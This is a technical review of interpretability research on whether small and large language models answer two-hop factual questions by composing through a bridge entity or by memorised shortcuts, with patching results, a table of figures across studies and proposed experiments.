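In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three of the smallest open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on 20 chains. Each model recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. When they were wrong, they often named the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In those cases the model had apparently completed the first hop but not the second.

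For each model, Yavuz took 10 or 11 chains that the model answered correctly and looked for 12 neurons that could change its answer to the bridge. For the chain from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, for example, Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations on a question about the film's main character, whose answer is "Simba", and copied them into the two-hop question. The models then began their answers with the bridge in 26 of 32 cases, while randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

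A handful of neurons can usually make a small model name the bridge, but this doesn't show that the model needed the bridge to reach the original answer. If the model were composing the two hops, a different bridge should lead to a different final answer, whereas here the model gave the bridge itself. Activations from an unrelated chain also removed 85 to 92% of the correct answer's lead over the bridge, so part of the effect is disruption. Several of the chains, such as the one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, also have obvious shortcuts.

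### The figures side by side

| Question | What was measured | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bridge represented? | Prompts whose graph has a bridge group | Gemma 2 2B | 97 of 100 | Patel and colleagues |
| Is the bridge represented? | Correct answers with the bridge decodable at the head | Llama 3 8B | 46% | Biran and colleagues |
| Can it affect the answer? | Bridge swaps that gave the matching new answer | Llama 3 8B | 85% | Yao and colleagues |
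| Can it affect the answer? | Chains where 12 neurons turned the answer into the bridge | Three models of 1–2B | 26 of 32 | Yavuz |
| Does the answer normally need it? | Correct answers lost when later positions could not read the bridge position | Three models of 7–8B | 40–48% | Shi |
| Is there a memorised link? | Chains that kept an old answer after an edit | GPT-J, LLaMA-2 7B | 15–24% | Ju and colleagues |
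| Does the answer ignore the head? | Answers unchanged after a head swap | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | Shi |
| Can the model compose without shortcuts? | SOCRATES, country bridges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Can the model compose without shortcuts? | SOCRATES, year bridges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Can the model compose without shortcuts? | Questions correct at some point in training | OLMo 7B | 13 of 110 | Yang and colleagues |
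| Can the model compose without shortcuts? | Wikidata chains with no direct link | Three large open models | 37–64% | Detkov and colleagues |
| Can the model compose without shortcuts? | One invented and one natural fact | Llama 3 8B | About 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
| What share passes through the bridge? | Not measured over many prompts | – | – | – |

The 97 graphs and the 40–48% of lost answers come from different models and different questions, so together they don't show that models nearly always represent the bridge and depend on it about half the time. Shi's attention block can also miss bridge information at other positions or remove information about the head. Even the two figures for how often models represent the bridge differ by a factor of two, largely because attribution graphs and Patchscopes detect different things.

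### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have used many factual questions to measure how much of the effect in a small open model is direct and how much passes through the bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* comes closest in method. It uses causal mediation analysis, the standard framework for splitting an effect between an intermediate step and everything else, but mainly to find the attention heads that carry the bridge in its puzzles rather than to measure how much each route contributes to each answer.

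The basic quantity is the natural indirect effect, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines as

$$NIE(a, a') = \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$$

Here $a$ is the original prompt, $a'$ is the comparison prompt, $M$ is the bridge representation and $Y$ is the answer's score. For the Dallas question, the researcher leaves "Dallas" in the prompt, replaces only the model's representation of Texas with the one for California, and records how far Austin's lead over Sacramento falls.

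An experiment that could settle the question would need to do the following:

1. Choose several hundred questions for which the model knows both facts, with states, countries, people and years as bridges. Count how often each head and answer appear together in a public training corpus. OLMo 7B would be a useful addition to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models, because its counts would be exact.
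2. Find a way to change the state without changing the city. One option is to average the model's internal states over many Texan cities, do the same for Californian cities, and add the difference to the state at "Dallas". The averages should come from questions about something other than capitals, so that they are less likely to contain the answer.
3. Apply the change at every layer and position where later steps could read the bridge, so that the model can't work out Texas again from "Dallas".
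4. Check that the model can still answer questions about Dallas itself, and that a change of the same size in a random direction has little effect.
5. Make the swap in both directions, and report the share for every question instead of only the average.

Another experiment by Yavuz also supports replacing the representation instead of switching it off. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capitals. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, not information about a particular capital. Switching them off alone would have made them look like part of the factual recall.

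Swapping in only one direction can give a misleading answer because the routes may compensate for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austin leads Sacramento by 6 on the Dallas prompt and trails by 6 on the Oakland prompt, a difference of 12. Putting California into the Dallas prompt lowers the lead only to 4, so the bridge's share is 2/12. Putting Texas into the Oakland prompt raises the lead from −6 to 2, so its share is 8/12. This could happen if the model had a memorised link from Dallas to Austin that made up for the missing Texas representation, but no such link from Oakland to Sacramento.

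The composition view predicts that the share stays high even for pairs that often appear together, like Dallas and Austin, while the shortcut view predicts that it falls as the head and the answer appear together more often, to a low level for the most familiar pairs. If the share depended heavily on whether the researcher changed transcoder features, neurons or whole internal states, that would support the sceptical view that present tools cannot reliably separate the two routes.

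## Whether the balance depends on model size

Larger models answer more two-hop questions correctly than smaller ones. They also memorise more, so their higher accuracy does not show that they compose more often or rely less on shortcuts.

In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 40 of 100 two-hop questions correctly, 20 by composition and 20 by shortcuts. A larger model answers 70 correctly, 30 by composition and 40 by shortcuts. The larger model composes more often, but shortcuts account for 57% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for the small model.

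*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how models' recall of scholarly references grows with size. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a combination of parameter count and how often the topic appears in training data. The curve implies that larger models gain mainly on rarer topics. This growth in recall should help both composition and shortcuts, because a model that knows more single facts has more pairs to compose and presumably also retains more direct links, like the one from Dallas to Austin. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that scaling can make composition worse by favouring memorised shortcuts.

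A single model can change how it answers two-hop questions during training without the change showing in its accuracy. Early in training, the small transformer studied by Zhang and colleagues already gave the correct answer a substantial probability, though the bridge entity had not clearly formed inside the model. The model had memorised the two-hop answers. Later in training, the bridge entity appeared at layer 5 and the second hop started at layer 6.

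### The LLaMA-2 measurements

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, who later built SOCRATES, ran the first systematic test across model sizes in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

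For the first hop, they took the hidden state $x^{\ell}$ at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to find the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name:

$$\text{recall}^{\ell} = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final state into logits. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described Stevie Wonder. If the model resolves the phrase, recall should be higher with the original wording more often than the 50% expected by chance.

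For the second hop, they compared the model's output on the two-hop prompt with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They calculated whether nudging the hidden state in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie Wonder would make the two outputs more alike. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed on a model with random weights.

| LLaMA-2, best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
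| First hop, entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Prompt types above 80%, first hop (entity changed) | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Prompt types above 80%, second hop | 10 of 52 | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Success on both hops together did not increase with size when the researchers changed the entity, and it rose only from 38% to 43% when they changed the relation, where chance is 25%.

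The rise in the first hop may be partly an artefact. With the entity changed, the 7B model's peak came at its last layer. The recall score there is the log probability that the next word is "Stevie", and a bridge that appears so late can't help with the answer. Larger models are better at predicting the next word, so they would score higher even if their first hop worked no better. This doesn't explain the result with the relation changed, where the 7B model peaked at layer 20.

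The flat second-hop result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test records only whether the nudge helps. A model in which the bridge supplies most of the answer can score the same as one in which it supplies very little, so the bridge-mediated share $S$ could have risen or fallen between 7B and 70B without changing these figures. Yang and colleagues describe their effects as a possible lower bound, because they changed one layer at a time and information about the bridge could act through other layers.

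### Accuracy when the model knows both facts

A larger model might do better on two-hop questions simply because it recalls more of the single facts. The compositionality gap controls for this by measuring the percentage of two-hop questions the model gets wrong among those for which it gets each step right.

Yang and colleagues noted that their second-hop result, which did not improve with model size, agreed with earlier work on GPT-3, in which the gap did not shrink as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap does shrink in newer model families. In Llama 3 it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in OLMo 2 from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and there was none between Llama 3 70B and the chat version of the 405B model. On SOCRATES, where shortcuts are much harder to use, model size had only a small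 effect.

Only two of the four tasks in this comparison are factual recall, one from a park to its country's capital and the other from a book to its author's birth year. The other two are arithmetic and translation. The models also had to infer the task from ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a written instruction, the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it, so some of the failures must have come from misidentifying the task.

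A smaller gap could reflect better composition or more memorised answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick's search for traces of the bridge doesn't settle which, although it covered several sizes:

| Model | Answers with a clear trace of the bridge or very little | Correlation between trace and accuracy across tasks ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 82% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 0.14 |
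| OLMo 2 13B | 77% | 0.45 |

Models at all four sizes seem to use both routes. But the first column would be the same even if the trace were faint in the smaller models and clear in the larger ones. The higher correlation in OLMo 2 13B might mean that composition matters more for its accuracy, but this is based on one model and a few tasks.

### Proprietary models in 2026

Proprietary models have become much better at chaining facts without written reasoning. A January 2026 question set combines facts that seldom appear together, such as someone's age at death and the element with that atomic number. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. The questions also avoid steps that a familiar phrase makes trivial, such as identifying "the 17th US president".

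Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 about 10% and 4%. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got these scores with prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

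Guessing and memorised links are unlikely to explain scores this high, so the best models now compose more often than their predecessors did. It is unclear whether size is the reason, because the companies do not publish parameter counts and the models also differ in training data and methods. Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%, so the gap between two models depends heavily on which facts are tested.

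GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. One question requires the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30%. But Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once. This gives it extra chances to recall a fact without adding parameters, so its advantage may have little to do with size.

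Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks and measures how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, not how they recall two linked facts. The closest result for open models comes from Detkov's team, which found 37 to 64% for three large models from different families.

### Gemma 3 4B and a method that works at every size

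Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the Dallas question and 96 others like it on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US state capitals and 30 of 51 about national capitals. Most of its wrong answers named the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich.

They used the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state into word scores as the logit lens does, but first applies the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the model's final output. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state containing that city among its top five words from layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. The recall score in the LLaMA-2 study relies on the logit lens, so it could have missed the bridge entity in the layers where the model needs it.

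The Jacobian lens also gives a direction in the hidden state for each word, which makes it possible to swap one state for another. If $d_o$ is the direction for the old state, $d_n$ the direction for the new one, and both have length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\, d_o + s\, |h \cdot d_o|\, d_n$$

The edit removes the old state from $h$ and adds $s$ times as much of the new one. With $s = 4$, swapping the state at the city's name produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and swapping the country produced the new country's capital in 98% of the national pairs. Random edits never worked. Swapping the direction for the city itself, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked less often, in 65% and 85% of pairs respectively.

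This is strong evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model composes. If Gemma went straight from the city to the capital, changing the city should work at least as well as changing the state. The result doesn't show that $S$ is above one-half, because the edit adds four times as much of the new state as it removes of the old one.

The order in which a lens finds words can mislead, as the national questions show. At the last word of the prompt, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or an earlier one in 77% of cases, as it would with a memorised shortcut. But swapping the country at the city's name nearly always changed the answer. Either the model uses both the shortcut and two-hop composition on these questions, or the lens detects the country late at the last word.

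The result also depends on which position is tested. Swapping the state at the last word produced the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of national ones, even though "Texas" is readable there. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California" instead of its capital. A researcher who tested only the last word could conclude that Gemma doesn't use the bridge at all.

Zahedi and colleagues tested two-hop questions at only one model size, but Jacobian lenses are available for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also ran a pilot on Gemma 3 1B with single facts, such as the capital of France. Swapping the country produced the new capital in 90% of cases, compared with 73% in the 4B model. The smaller model can evidently get from a given country to its capital, so if it does worse on two-hop questions, it may be failing to form the bridge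 or forming it too late.

### A comparison across Qwen3, on a different task

No published work compares attribution graphs for two-hop recall across several sizes of one model family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a similar method on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the same prompts and per-layer transcoders at every size, but its task is choosing between "a" and "an". For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an" because the next word will be "accountant".

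The two smallest models always chose "a". In the larger models, accuracy on the "an" prompts rose with size, but only the 14B model exceeded 80%. The researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", and measured how much of the prompt's influence on the output passed through them. On "an" prompts, this share was higher when the model answered correctly.

The mechanism was already present in smaller models that could not use it reliably. Qwen3 4B and 8B had features for the planned word, and multiplying these features by 5 made the models choose "an" much more often on prompts they had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Far fewer of the relevant features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded.

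Two-hop recall could develop in the same way, with small models representing the bridge on some questions and larger ones doing so on nearly all. But the resemblance is only suggestive, because choosing "an" has no strong equivalent of the memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The study therefore can't show whether larger models would move towards composition or away from it. The researchers also remark that the two-hop recall circuit in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to the one in the far larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests the same steps exist at both sizes, but they can contribute very different amounts to each model's answer.

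### Layers and training data

Larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as more parameters, and composition may need the extra layers. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two to four facts. The number of layers required grew linearly with chain length, while the training data required grew exponentially.

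Comparing Qwen3 models can partly separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36. If the share of answers reached through the bridge entity rises from 1.7B to 4B but stays level within each pair, depth is a more likely cause than parameter count.

Training data can matter even in a model with many layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on a prompt that gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give a birth year that could be found only by combining the two kinds of statement. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, so a model of that size is not guaranteed to manage two-hop reasoning.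 The result may not apply to factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, because the test supplied the facts in the prompt and Llama was trained on about 15 times as much text.

Larger models are not necessarily better at two-hop composition. GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B when Balesni and colleagues tested them on pairs of invented facts.

### What a clean test would need

The experiment in the previous section would measure $S$ at only one model size, but repeating it across a model family would show whether the balance changes with size. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are the best candidates because both have public transcoders at several sizes. Since $S$ is a ratio, it can be compared across models even if one model's logits are generally larger than another's.

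Researchers should ask every model the same questions and check that it knows both facts each question requires. The double gate procedure in *Composition Collapse* (2026) is suitable for this. It breaks each question into single facts and matching sub-questions, tests the model on both, and counts a wrong answer to the full question as a failure of composition only if the model passes both tests.

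Keeping only the questions whose facts every model knows would favour those with the strongest shortcuts, because the facts that even a 0.6B model knows are mostly famous ones, whose heads and answers are also likely to appear together in training text. If each model had its own set of questions, the larger models' sets would include rarer facts with weaker shortcuts, so $S$ could rise with size even if all the models treated any given question the same way. The researcher should compare sizes on the shared questions, then separately on the rarer facts that only the larger models know, and group both sets by how often the head and the answer appear together.

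The transcoders also have to be equally good across model sizes, and giving them the same number of features doesn't ensure that. All the Qwen3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer, but the larger models have wider residual streams and probably more to represent. If the larger models' transcoders miss more of the bridge, $S$ will seem to fall as models grow. The researcher should match the transcoders on how much of the MLP output they reproduce, and repeat the measurement with a method that needs no transcoder, such as the Jacobian lens or a swap of averaged hidden states.

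The right layers for the swap will also differ between model sizes. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the state at "Dallas" with the one from the Oakland prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, because the necessary information had already reached the last word. Finding this point first in each model would prevent a swap made at too late a layer from being mistaken for evidence of weak composition.

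If larger models compose more, $S$ should rise with size among questions whose heads and answers appear together equally often. If they mainly memorise more, $S$ should fall, especially for common pairs. Both could happen at once, with $S$ rising for rare pairs and falling for common ones such as Dallas and Austin. The average over all questions would then barely change.

### Models under about 10 billion parameters

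There is evidence for composition in models well below the 7 to 8 billion parameters used in the main patching experiments. Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B change their answers to match a new state. At around a billion parameters, the only evidence is that models often name the bridge when they get a two-hop question wrong, and that Gemma 3 1B can use a country supplied to it. There is no sign among these models of a particular size at which composition begins.

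Even when the model knows both facts, accuracy probably improves with size within this range, since the gap in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 is over 70% for the 1B models and narrows fastest among the smaller ones. How much of the improvement comes from composition is unknown.

The main evidence that weaker models rely more on shortcuts comes from comparing GPT-J with Llama 3 8B. The two have similar sizes (6 and 8 billion parameters) but were trained years apart on different data, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of size. No published data show whether Qwen3 8B relies more on the bridge entity, relative to shortcuts, than Qwen3 0.6B does.
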